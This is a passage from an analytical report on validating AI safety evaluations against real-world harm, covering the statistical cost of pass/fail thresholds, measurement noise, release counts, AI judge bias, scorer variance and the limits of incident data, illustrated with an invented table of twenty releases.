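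Later work supports part of this argument. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), measured how closely scores on individual multiple-choice questions correlated with the computing power used in training. When the score was the log probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions in one science benchmark. When the score compared the correct answer with the wrong options, that share fell to 40%. Marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Much of the drop therefore came before the pass/fail step, so a graded score can also be hard to predict.

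Graded scores can still be useful for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a testbed in which probability-based scores made five benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target computing power.

But some jumps remain under graded scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two sets of exam questions in three ways, two of them continuous, and each time found a tipping point where the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level.

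Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many model sizes, some runs learned to add longer numbers than they had seen in training and others largely failed, with few in between. The two clusters remained under a continuous measure of error.

They found the same pattern in a small language model after resetting its last layer and retraining it 80 times. Here, the failed runs had mostly not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the gap between the clusters is weak evidence about knowledge. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

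All-or-nothing tasks have one advantage in safety tests. If a weapon works only when every step is right, the pass rate on whole tasks may follow harm more closely than the average number of completed steps. That is a reason to include such tasks and report their pass rate, but not to reduce the whole test to a single pass or fail. Reporting partial scores as well can show progress before the first pass.

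### How much a verdict removes

Statisticians have known for decades that researchers lose information when they dichotomise a graded measurement, or replace it with one of two values. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, gives a formula for the loss when the measurements follow a normal distribution.

Let X be the test score and Y the outcome, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Then Y = ρX + noise, where the noise is independent of X. The verdict V is 1 if X is above the cut-off c, and 0 otherwise. Write φ(c) for the height of the standard normal curve at c, and Φ(c) for the share of the distribution below c.

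1. The covariance of V and X is the integral of xφ(x) from c upwards, which equals φ(c).
2. The noise has nothing to do with V, so the covariance of V and Y is ρφ(c).
3. V is 1 with probability 1 − Φ(c), so its variance is Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c)).
4. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

corr(V, Y) = ρ × φ(c) / √(Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))).

The fraction is always below 1, and it shrinks as the cut-off moves away from the middle. This table shows what happens to a true R² of 0.80:

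| Share of releases beyond the cut-off | Cut-off c | Correlation multiplied by | R² multiplied by | R² after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 0.585 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 1 in 20 | 1.64 | 0.473 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.268 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Safety thresholds are usually meant to catch rare and alarming results, so the lower rows are probably more realistic than the first. Ensor and Weir cite a rule of thumb from earlier papers that a surrogate is valid if its R² exceeds 0.80 and poor if it is below 0.50. By that rule, a cut at one release in ten would make a borderline valid surrogate, with an R² of about 0.80, look poor.

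Cutting a graded measurement into pass or fail also makes a real association harder to detect. With a correlation of 0.30 and 80 observations, Cohen calculates a 78% chance of a statistically significant result from the graded measurement, but only 57% after a cut at the average. The graded measurement would give the same 57% with just 50 observations, so the cut is equivalent to discarding 30 of the 80. A cut one standard deviation from the average is equivalent to discarding about 55%. A psychologist can compensate by recruiting more people, but a developer can't easily produce more major releases.

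Analysts might also reduce harm to two values, such as whether or not a serious incident followed a release. If both the test and harm are cut at the median, a correlation of ρ becomes 2 arcsin(ρ)/π, and an R² of 0.80 falls to 0.50. The second cut lowers R² only slightly further here because the association is so strong. Cohen had assumed that it would lower R² by the same proportion as the first, which would give 0.32. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) point out this error in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*.

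### When a cut makes a test look better

Dichotomising doesn't reliably make conclusions more cautious, although some researchers accept the loss of information because they think an association that survives it must be strong. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 observations from a population with a correlation of 0.10, and splitting one variable at the median raised the measured correlation in 41% of them. With a true correlation of 0.50, this happened in 10%. It happened more often in smaller samples, so a set of 20 releases would be especially prone to it.

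Splitting two correlated predictors into high and low groups can make one look useful even when it adds nothing to the other. MacCallum and colleagues constructed 100 observations in which one predictor correlated 0.70 with the outcome, a second correlated 0.35 with it, and the two predictors correlated 0.50 with each other. A regression on the graded values gave the second predictor a coefficient of exactly zero. After they split both predictors at the median, the second had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02).

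Suppose analysts try to separate safety from general capability by sorting models into "frontier" and "other". Capability still varies within each group, and the pass/fail result of a safety test can pick up some of that variation. The test could then seem to predict harm even if it adds no information about harm beyond what a knowledge exam provides.

### Most verdicts do not change

The formula applies directly if the verdict is about the change between models, such as "riskier than its predecessor by more than a set amount". Developers usually judge each model against a fixed threshold instead. The effect of a release on the verdict is then the new verdict minus the old one, which is 1 if only the new model exceeds the threshold, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise.

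Successive models tend to have similar scores, so most of these changes are zero. If scores vary around a constant level and each has a correlation of r with the one before, the factor that multiplies the correlation becomes

φ(c) × √(2(1 − r) / P),

where P is the share of releases that change the verdict. When successive scores are unrelated, r is 0 and the result is the same as before. For a threshold at the median, P is arccos(r)/π. With r = 0.9, only about 14% of releases change the verdict, and the factor is 0.399 × √(0.2/0.144), or 0.47. A true R² of 0.80 then falls to 0.18, even though the threshold is in the best possible place.

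The problem is worse when scores rise steadily, because the verdict changes only once, when a model first crosses the threshold. The slope of the line then depends on how harm changed after that single release.

If no release crosses the threshold, or all of them do, the verdict has no variance, so the slope d_ab/d_aa and the trial-level R² both become 0/0 and cannot be estimated. The three Mythos models that stayed below CB-2 are an example. The risk is high for any rare verdict. If each of 20 independent releases has a 5% chance of crossing a threshold, there is a 36% chance that none will.

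### Twenty invented releases

The releases in this table are invented. The score is the percentage of tasks a model would pass if testers could give it an unlimited number of them. The pass rate comes from 200 tasks, so it is partly down to chance. A model crosses the threshold if its pass rate is at least 60%. Harm is the number of reports per million users.

| Release | Score | Pass rate | Threshold crossed? | Harm |
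|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 32 | No | 40 |
| 2 | 42 | 39 | No | 44 |
| 3 | 36 | 35 | No | 42 |
| 4 | 44 | 48 | No | 49 |
| 5 | 48 | 49 | No | 48 |
| 6 | 38 | 33 | No | 45 |
| 7 | 52 | 55 | No | 52 |
| 8 | 54 | 52 | No | 50 |
| 9 | 50 | 50 | No | 47 |
| 10 | 60 | 64 | Yes | 53 |
| 11 | 66 | 63 | Yes | 54 |
| 12 | 58 | 56 | No | 49 |
| 13 | 58 | 59 | No | 52 |
| 14 | 74 | 70 | Yes | 59 |
| 15 | 62 | 61 | Yes | 52 |
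| 16 | 66 | 72 | Yes | 57 |
| 17 | 74 | 76 | Yes | 62 |
| 18 | 68 | 71 | Yes | 57 |
| 19 | 70 | 64 | Yes | 61 |
| 20 | 68 | 69 | Yes | 59 |

Comparing each release with the one before gives 19 changes, and these values of the trial-level R²:

| Measure | Variance of its changes | Covariance with changes in harm | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 68.0 | 34.1 | 0.80 |
| Pass rate | 89.4 | 35.1 | 0.64 |
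| Verdict | 0.164 | 0.944 | 0.25 |

The variance of the changes in harm is 21.4 in each case.

Chance variation in the 200-task test lowers the score's R² from 0.80 to 0.64. With 2,000 tasks, the R² would average about 0.77, so the company could recover most of the loss by testing more. More testing would not raise the verdict's R² of 0.25, because the same models would cross the threshold even if the company knew every score exactly.

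Only three of the 19 changes between releases alter the verdict (releases 10, 12 and 14). For the other 16, a line based on verdicts predicts the same rise of 0.7 harm reports per million users, while the actual changes range from −7 to 7. Suppose the next release raises the score from 68 to 78. The line based on scores predicts about 5 more reports per million users, but the line based on verdicts still predicts 0.7 because release 20 had already crossed the threshold.

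The table also shows a problem that *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) describes in medicine. People just either side of a cut-off count as very different, while people far apart on the same side count as alike. Release 13 (59% pass rate) has the same verdict as release 1 (32%) but a different one from release 15 (61%).

The result also depends on the cut-off. Raising it from 50% to 75% in steps of 5 points gives R² values of 0.10, 0.17, 0.25, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.13. At 80%, no model crosses it, so R² can't be calculated. An analyst who tried every cut-off would be tempted to report 60%, which gives the highest R². Altman and Royston warn strongly against choosing such an "optimal" cut-off, because it exaggerates the association and makes the confidence interval too narrow.

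Reporting only whether each model scored higher than its predecessor would lose less information than reporting whether it passed a fixed threshold. Of the 19 changes, 11 would count as higher, and the R² would be 0.57. The loss is smaller because this split falls close to the middle of the changes, where the least information is lost. But it can't show whether a model is dangerous in absolute terms, which is why companies use fixed thresholds.

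### Can a correction undo the loss?

Since the formula gives the loss, analysts could try to reverse it. The biserial correlation does this by dividing the observed correlation by the factor for the cut:

biserial correlation = observed correlation × √(Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))) / φ(c).

They can work out c from the share of releases beyond the threshold, so they don't need the scores. If half of the releases are beyond the threshold and the observed R² is 0.51, the corrected R² is 0.51/0.64, or 0.80.

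This correction works if the hidden scores follow a normal distribution, an assumption that the latent-variable method for yes-or-no surrogates in medicine also often relies on. You can't check this from the verdicts alone, because any continuous distribution of scores can produce half passes and half fails. A company that kept the scores could check, but it wouldn't need the correction because it could use the scores directly.

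The correction can be far off if it assumes the wrong distribution. Suppose models fall into two tight clusters, those that have an ability and those that lack it, as in some of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A pass/fail threshold between the clusters loses almost no information, so if the observed R² is 0.60, the true R² is also about 0.60. The correction would raise it to 0.94. It would raise an observed R² of 0.70 to 1.10, which is impossible because R² cannot exceed 1.

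The correction also magnifies chance errors. If one release in ten is beyond the threshold, the correction divides the observed R² by 0.34, which makes any error about three times as large. In the invented data, correcting the "higher or lower" result gives an R² of 0.91 instead of 0.80, because 19 changes are too few for a precise estimate. This form of the correction doesn't work for changes in a fixed-threshold verdict, which have three possible values. For those changes, analysts would need a model of how successive scores are related, and would have to estimate it from even less information. If every release has the same verdict, no correction is possible.

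### What if harm has a real step?

The formula assumes that harm rises linearly with the score, which may not be true. A model might be useless to an attacker until it can complete the last difficult step, after which harm rises sharply and then levels off. In that case, a pass/fail result could predict harm better than a score.

In the extreme case, harm has one low value for all scores below the median and one high value for all scores above it. A pass/fail verdict with its threshold at the median then predicts harm perfectly (R² = 1), while a straight line through the scores has an R² of only 0.64, by the same formula as before.

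This advantage depends on putting the threshold in the right place. If the company sets it so that only one release in ten crosses, the R² of the verdict falls from 1 to 0.11, while the R² of the score stays at 0.64. The covariance of the two yes-or-no values is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the correlation is 0.05/0.15, or one third. So even when harm has a step, the score is the safer choice for anyone unsure where the step is.

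Analysts can also use graded scores to look for the step by plotting harm against the score, fitting a curve, or comparing several possible thresholds on releases they left out of the fit. They can't do this with pass/fail verdicts alone because, as *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* points out, two groups can never reveal a non-linear relationship. Cohen accepts that dichotomising can strengthen a correlation when there is a step, but still considers it much worse than modelling the step with the full data.

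MacCallum and colleagues allow two rare exceptions. One applies when a separate analysis shows that there are two types of people and a clear point on the scale that divides them. The other applies to counts where very many cases sit at one extreme. Many people smoke no cigarettes, for example, so dividing a sample into smokers and non-smokers makes sense, although it ignores how much the smokers smoke. A dangerous-capability test on which most models fail every task might also qualify. "Has passed at least one task" could be a useful category, but the number of passes would still matter among models that have passed any.

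### The case for cut-offs

Test results can be more or less reassuring, but a company still has to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to use. Some people conclude that the pass/fail verdict is the right thing to validate.

Doctors make the same kind of decision when they diagnose high blood pressure. Altman and Royston agree that such labels help in treating patients but see no need for them in statistical analysis. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* draws the same distinction for cancer tests, where doctors need categories to make decisions but researchers can find out whether a marker predicts anything without them.

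This seems right for AI too. A developer can study how scores relate to harm and then choose a threshold for decisions. A developer who records only verdicts at one threshold can't tell later what the results would have been at another. The myeloma researchers could compare different cut-offs for residual cancer only because laboratories had measured more than a yes or no.

Cut-offs are also easy to understand, make results comparable with earlier studies that used the same cut-offs, and can match the stages at which treatment changes. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, guidance for a large German health study, lists these advantages along with drawbacks that include lost information, arbitrary choices and sudden steps in risk that make no biological sense.

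Another advantage of a pass/fail threshold is that it commits people to a decision in advance, which may matter more for AI companies than for doctors. If a company announces that a 60% pass rate will trigger stronger safeguards, it can't easily decide after seeing a 63% that the result is fine. A graded score leaves more room to argue that a result is acceptable, especially when a delay would be expensive. But a threshold commits a company only if outsiders can tell what would cross it. CB-2 is defined in words without a numerical cutoff, so deciding whether a model crosses it still depends heavily on judgement.

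Converting a noisy score to pass or fail leaves the noise in place and can greatly enlarge its effect near the threshold. A model whose true pass rate is exactly at the threshold is about as likely to pass as to fail. Some testers may still trust a score to separate high from low, even if they don't trust it to the nearest point. MacCallum and colleagues tested this idea with simulated measurements that had a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variance was real and the rest was error. After they split the scores at the median, reliability fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true value.

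A better argument for cut-offs is that they may help when outcomes are rare, as serious AI harm is. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, suggests that thresholds fixed in advance can be a reasonable compromise when there are too few events to support a complicated model. But with a single test, a cut-off doesn't make the model any simpler, because analysts must estimate two numbers either way: the intercept and slope of a straight line through graded scores, or the averages of the pass and fail groups. A cut-off could help more when analysts combine many measurements into one index.

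### Publish the counts with the verdict

Companies could give a clear verdict and still provide useful data by publishing the number of tasks, the number of passes and the threshold alongside it. For release 12 in the invented data, the report would read "threshold not crossed: 112 passes in 200 tasks, threshold 120". Anyone can use these numbers to calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 63%. The interval includes the 60% threshold, so the verdict could well have been different with another set of tasks. Outsiders could also calculate the change from the previous release and its standard error.

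If a company considers exact counts too sensitive, it could publish a few grades instead. Altman and Royston note that four or five groups can preserve most of the information. If a normally distributed score is divided into equally common grades, a true R² of 0.80 falls to 0.69 with four grades and 0.72 with five, compared with 0.51 for a pass/fail cutoff at the median. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk already create three grades, which could preserve an R² of 0.63 if they were equally common. But Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were both in the middle grade. For validation, the grades need to be narrow enough to separate the models that companies release.

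Pass counts from different releases are comparable only if the test stays the same. When a developer replaces tasks that have become too easy, it could run both versions of the test on at least one model, so that analysts can separate a change in the test from a change in the model. It should also report how many attempts each model had at each task, since a model can pass more tasks with ten attempts than with one. For tasks with many steps, the number of completed steps would help too, because it can show progress even when a model passes no tasks.

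## How many releases, and how precise a test, would a validation need?

Random errors in either the test results or the harm figures usually weaken the observed link between them, which statisticians call attenuation. A test that predicts harm well can therefore look almost useless if either measurement is noisy.

### How noise lowers R²

Let d_aa be the variance of the true changes in test score between releases, and V_S the average variance of the errors in measuring them. The observed changes then have a variance of d_aa + V_S. The share of this variance that is real is the reliability of the test effects:

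κ_S = d_aa / (d_aa + V_S).

The reliability of the harm effects, κ_T, has the same form. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, they leave the covariance of the effects unchanged on average but increase both variances in the denominator of R². Schultzberg shows that, with enough data,

observed R² = κ_S × κ_T × true R².

In his customer-support example, the true effects on the test have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, so κ_S is 0.8. For the outcome, the true effects and the errors each have a variance of 0.09, so κ_T is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed R² is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

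Developers can raise κ_S by adding tasks, and the number they need depends on how much releases really differ. If pass rates are near 50% and each model attempts its own set of n independent tasks, the error variance of a change is about 5,000/n, in squared percentage points. A reliability of 0.9 then requires:

| Standard deviation of true changes in pass rate | Tasks per model |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 11,250 |
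| 5 points | 1,800 |
| 10 points | 450 |

Giving both models the same tasks can reduce these numbers, because some of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out.

Noise in the harm figures is harder to reduce than noise in the pass rates, because developers can write more tasks but nobody would want more incidents. The 20 invented releases in the previous section had an average of about 52 harm reports per million users, and the R² between changes in pass rate and changes in harm was 0.64. That calculation treated the harm rates as exact. If each model had only a million users, chance would add an error variance of about 103 to the changes in harm, because the variance of a count of independent events is roughly the count itself and each change involves two counts. The true variance of the changes was 21.4, so κ_T would be 0.17 and R² would fall to about 0.11. With ten million users per model,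 κ_T would be 0.68 and R² about 0.43.

### Subtracting the noise

Analysts who know the error variances can subtract them:

corrected R² = covariance² / [(variance of test effects − V_S) × (variance of harm effects − V_T)].

In Schultzberg's example, the observed variances are 5 and 0.18 and the squared covariance is 0.216. The uncorrected R² is 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24, and the corrected R² is 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60.

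He tested this correction on simulated sets of 200 product changes. When the errors were as large as the true variation and the true R² was 0.50, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. The correction removed nearly all the bias, but individual estimates were still typically off by 0.17. When the errors had twice the variance of the true effects, the corrected estimate averaged 0.58 and was typically off by 0.28. With only 20 or so releases, the estimates would be even further off.

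The correction also depends on accurate error variances. In another simulation, reported standard errors were 20% too small, and a true R² of 0.60 came out as 0.34. Often, reports give no error estimate to subtract. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included a version of the same virology test, but only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Similarly, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reports on fairness gave single figures with no measure of variability.

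With a bare verdict, readers can't even calculate the missing error variance from the numbers of tasks and passes.

### Releases that passed an earlier check

Another failure occurs when the data include only changes that passed an earlier screen. With the correction, this can make the test look better, even though a narrow range of scores usually weakens a correlation.

Suppose the true R² is 0.6, both true variances are 1 and both error variances are 0.5, but a company keeps records only for changes with above-average test results. The observed variance of the test effects then falls from 1.5 to about 0.55. The analyst still subtracts 0.5 for noise, which leaves a denominator close to zero, and the formula gives an R² of about 2.4. Schultzberg's method replaces an impossible result with the nearest possible one, so the estimate becomes 1.

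Public records of AI releases are probably screened in this way, since companies may never release a model that does badly in internal tests. Schultzberg gives a correction based on the distribution of the changes that remain, but analysts can use it only if they know the company's screening rule.

### Shared errors can make a useless test look good

All of this assumes that errors in the test are unrelated to errors in the outcome, which may not hold if a company measures both in the same user sessions. When Schultzberg gave the two errors a correlation of 0.3, the corrected estimate of R² rose to 0.86, although the true value was 0.60. With a correlation of 0.5, it reached 0.98.

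Cancer screening shows how serious the problem can be. Trials take many years to measure deaths, so researchers have proposed using the number of late-stage cancers as a surrogate. In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of ten trials with 20,000 people per group. In the first simulation, screening had no effect on late-stage cancers or deaths, so the trials contained no information about how the two effects are related. An ordinary regression still found a statistically significant link 94% of the time.

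Both results come from the same people, as they did in the small centres in the eye trial, so the random errors in the two estimates are correlated. Long and colleagues prove that this correlation is always positive when late-stage cancer is deadlier than early-stage cancer.

| Simulated trials | People per group | Significant link found |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on either outcome | 20,000 | 94% |
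| Same effect on late-stage cancer in every trial, none on deaths | 20,000 | 86% |
| Mixed effects, unrelated across trials | 20,000 | 17% |
| Mixed effects, unrelated across trials | 100,000 | 7% |

A sound test would find a link in about 5% of cases. Larger trials helped in the mixed case because real differences between trials then outweighed the errors. Weighting the trials by size would not have helped, because all the trials in each simulation were the same size.

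Long and colleagues also re-examined four real trials of ovarian cancer screening, where earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.99 between the effects on the surrogate and on deaths. For three of the four, the 90% confidence region included zero effect on deaths. The fourth had only 27 cancer deaths. They conclude that these trials provide little evidence about the surrogate, and they recommend regression across trials only when the model accounts for the errors in the estimated effects, as the one by Daniels and Hughes does.

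For most AI releases, no person or prompt supplies both the test result and the harm result, so errors in the two seem more likely to be independent and to weaken the measured link between them. Uplift trials are an exception. A company could also create shared errors by using the same automated classifier to score its test and to count misuse after release.

### What 20 or 50 releases can show

Even without measurement error, R² is very uncertain when there are few releases. Analysts can calculate an approximate 95% interval with Fisher's z-transformation. They convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] and add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of comparisons, then convert the ends back to correlations and square them.

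An observed R² of 0.64 means a correlation of 0.8 and a Fisher z of 1.10. With 20 releases, each compared with its predecessor, the 95% margin of error on z is 1.96/√17, or 0.48. The interval for z runs from 0.62 to 1.57, which gives an R² between 0.31 and 0.84.

| Comparisons | 95% interval for an observed R² of 0.64 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.12 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.31 to 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.45 to 0.78 |
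| 200 | 0.55 to 0.71 |

By the rule of thumb that Ensor and Weir cite, 20 releases could not distinguish a poor surrogate (below 0.50) from a valid one (above 0.80). Fifty could rule out a valid surrogate but not a poor one. An estimate of just over 0.8 would need about 26 comparisons for its lower limit to reach the 0.6 that i2TEAMM required in myeloma. In simulations by Ge and colleagues, which used 10 to 30 trials, even an excellent surrogate often failed i2TEAMM's criteria.

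Correcting for noise widens the interval further. With 20 comparisons, an observed R² of 0.24 has an interval from about 0 to 0.59. If the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, as in Schultzberg's example, analysts divide the estimate and the interval's endpoints by their product, 0.4. The estimate rises to 0.60, but the interval then runs from almost 0 to beyond 1, which excludes almost no possible value of R².

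Real intervals would probably be wider still because the comparisons are not independent. If a model scores well by chance, the measured change from its predecessor will be too large and the measured change to its successor will be too small.

### How many releases share a test?

The number of releases with comparable results seems to be close to the 20-comparison row of the table. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected public measurements of 62 AI systems up to August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Only 26 of the 62 systems had a time horizon estimate, and all 26 were closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. Costa chose the systems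 for his analysis, so this isn't a count of all releases. The 26 models provide fewer than 26 comparisons with a predecessor, and each comparison would also need a harm figure.

Testers also change their tests. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Across the seven systems Costa found with results on both versions, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in scale between the versions would require results from about 31 systems on both.

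The estimates for the newest models are especially imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave an upper limit 2.3 times the estimate. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same difficulty measuring hacking skills. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI limits how much text models can process per task so that results stay comparable over time. AISI's suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite could not measure how much better a successor was at tasks of that length.

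*Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine providers publish safety comparisons between versions of their models, but tests with the same name may differ. On the virology test in OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. When the test's developer asked them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. As Reed and colleagues point out, the easier format may have hidden a real improvement. In a validation, the change from o1 to o3 would be recorded as either zero or nine points, depending on the format.

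### Eighty-one models and a test with little left to measure

Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests cover more models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests maintained at Stanford. On three of the four HELM Safety datasets that appear to measure refusal, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item.

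This makes the reliability of changes very low because little real variation is left. Suppose models pass about 93% of 200 tasks and true changes have a standard deviation of 2 points. The true variance is 4 and the error variance is about 6.5, so the reliability, κ_S, is only 0.38. Harder tasks would help more than additional models.

On the fourth dataset, HarmBench, models passed 67% of items on average. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which items models passed and failed. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. The best statistical model with a single tendency had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. One with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258. Using separate tendencies still improved predictions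 when the copyright items were removed, but by less.

A single score can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the harm under study. About a quarter of HarmBench's 400 items ask for copyrighted text, and a model's performance on these probably depends mostly on what it memorised in training. If a developer raised the pass rate on these items from 50% to 100%, the total score would rise by about 12.5 points, even if the model helped with weapons or hacking as much as before. An analyst who compared total scores with cybercrime reports would count this as a large improvement in safety. Using the score on the cybercrime items alone would avoid the problem, but there are only 67, so the result would be noisier.

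The audit also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated tendency to refuse, and they still differed on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues scored the three kinds of request separately, only one such item remained. Much of the apparent difference between developers may therefore come from combining different kinds of request into one score. But the estimates of each tendency use the same items, so they could also hide real differences between developers.

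### When the judge makes mistakes

Human experts can't grade every answer in a large test, so testers often use another AI model as a judge. HELM Safety uses two such judges. A judge's mistakes matter little if it makes them equally often for the two models being compared, but they can reverse the result if it makes them more often for one.

Sensitivity is the share of safe answers that the judge marks as safe, and specificity is the share of unsafe answers that it marks as unsafe. If both are the same for the old and new models, then

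observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change.

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, every change shrinks to 85% of its true size. R² stays the same because all the changes shrink by the same factor.

Now suppose the new model writes in a different style, and the judge recognises only 87% of its safe answers. Schultzberg works through this case for answer quality, and the arithmetic is the same for safety. The old model answers safely 63% of the time and the new one 65%, a true improvement of 2 points:

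old model: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new model: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%.

The judge's results show a fall of 0.25 points. Adding tasks only makes this wrong estimate more precise. If testers know only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most 3 points between the models, the true change could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

Testers can correct this error by having people label answers from both models, but they would need about 2,000 safe answers from each model to estimate the difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one percentage point.

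Such differences do occur. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges graded the same answers, and the choice of judge changed a model's rate of appropriate responses by up to about 20 points. Judges were also more lenient towards models from their own provider, whose odds of a favourable grade were about 40% higher. This favouritism might largely cancel out when a company compares two of its own models, but only if the judge favours both equally. Leniency can also vary between models without favouritism. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), a Gemini 3 judge scored every model higher than people did, by 0.36 to 1.08 points depending on the model.

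A well-defined test can reduce the problem. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI that controls physical machines, supplies reference answers and fixed criteria. Replacing its GPT-5 judge with a Claude or Gemini model changed no score by more than 1.5 points. For validation, however, a change in the gap between two models matters more than a change in either model's score. On one part of the benchmark, the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 4.6 points with the GPT-5 judge to 2.5 with the Gemini judge.

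### Scorers and prompts

A benchmark's result depends on both its prompts and its scorer, which includes the judge, its instructions and the cut-off for an unsafe answer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two by applying the scorer from each of five harmful-request benchmarks to the prompts from all five, which gave 25 combinations. Each of 13 open models answered every prompt once, so all five scorers graded the same answers.

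Changing the scorer affected the share of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive because they had so few models.

On the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of answers as unsafe, while the strictest of the other scorers, which requires specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. A company that changed scorers between releases could therefore create a huge apparent change in safety. Using the same scorer for every release would avoid this problem, but a scorer that marks nearly every answer as unsafe leaves almost no room for models to differ.

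The rankings are more relevant to validation because they don't depend on how harsh a scorer is overall. Models at the safe and unsafe extremes kept similar ranks in all the combinations that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared. Those in the middle moved much more, and one model adapted for finance moved nine places out of 13. Successive releases from one developer may be about as similar to each other as these middle models are. If so, the choice of scorer could decide whether the newer release appears safer. The study used small open models, so the size of the effect may differ for leading ones.

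Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. Their rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. The choice of benchmark would therefore probably matter less when comparing fraud scores with fraud reports than when comparing privacy scores with privacy complaints.

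## Which real-world harms can be counted, and how late do they appear?

Even a precise test can't be validated without harm figures to compare it with. Each type of harm needs a stable definition, so that two people would count the same event the same way. Investigators must be able to link each event to a particular model, and analysts need to know how many people used that model. Reports must arrive early enough to be useful, and few should be missing. No current source does well on all five points.

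| Outcome | Definition | Link to a model | Measure of use | Delay | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in public databases | Broad | Weak, rarely names a version | None | Days to years | Depends on news coverage |
| Misuse that developers detect | Differs by company | Strong for their own models | Known to the company | Weeks to months | Detected cases only |
| Incidents that the law makes developers report | Fixed, severe events only | Strong, but not public | Not public | Days after discovery | Depends on discovery |
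| Software flaws that attackers exploit | Fairly clear | Almost none | Unsuitable | Often months | Differs by catalogue |
| Catastrophes | Clear | Probably strong | Number of releases | Unknown | High, but all zeros |

### News reports and legal reports

The best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, rely mainly on news coverage. Their counts can therefore rise when journalists pay more attention to AI, even if harm stays the same. Journalists writing about a scam may name a company's chatbot but seldom its version. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) judge AI incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis and note that old incidents may be weak evidence of how new models behave.

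The incidents also have to match the test. A test of hacking skills shouldn't predict how often people make deepfakes, so an analyst would have to count only the hacking incidents, which leaves even fewer. Some incidents won't match any test, because 170 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed cover only predefined, well-understood risks.

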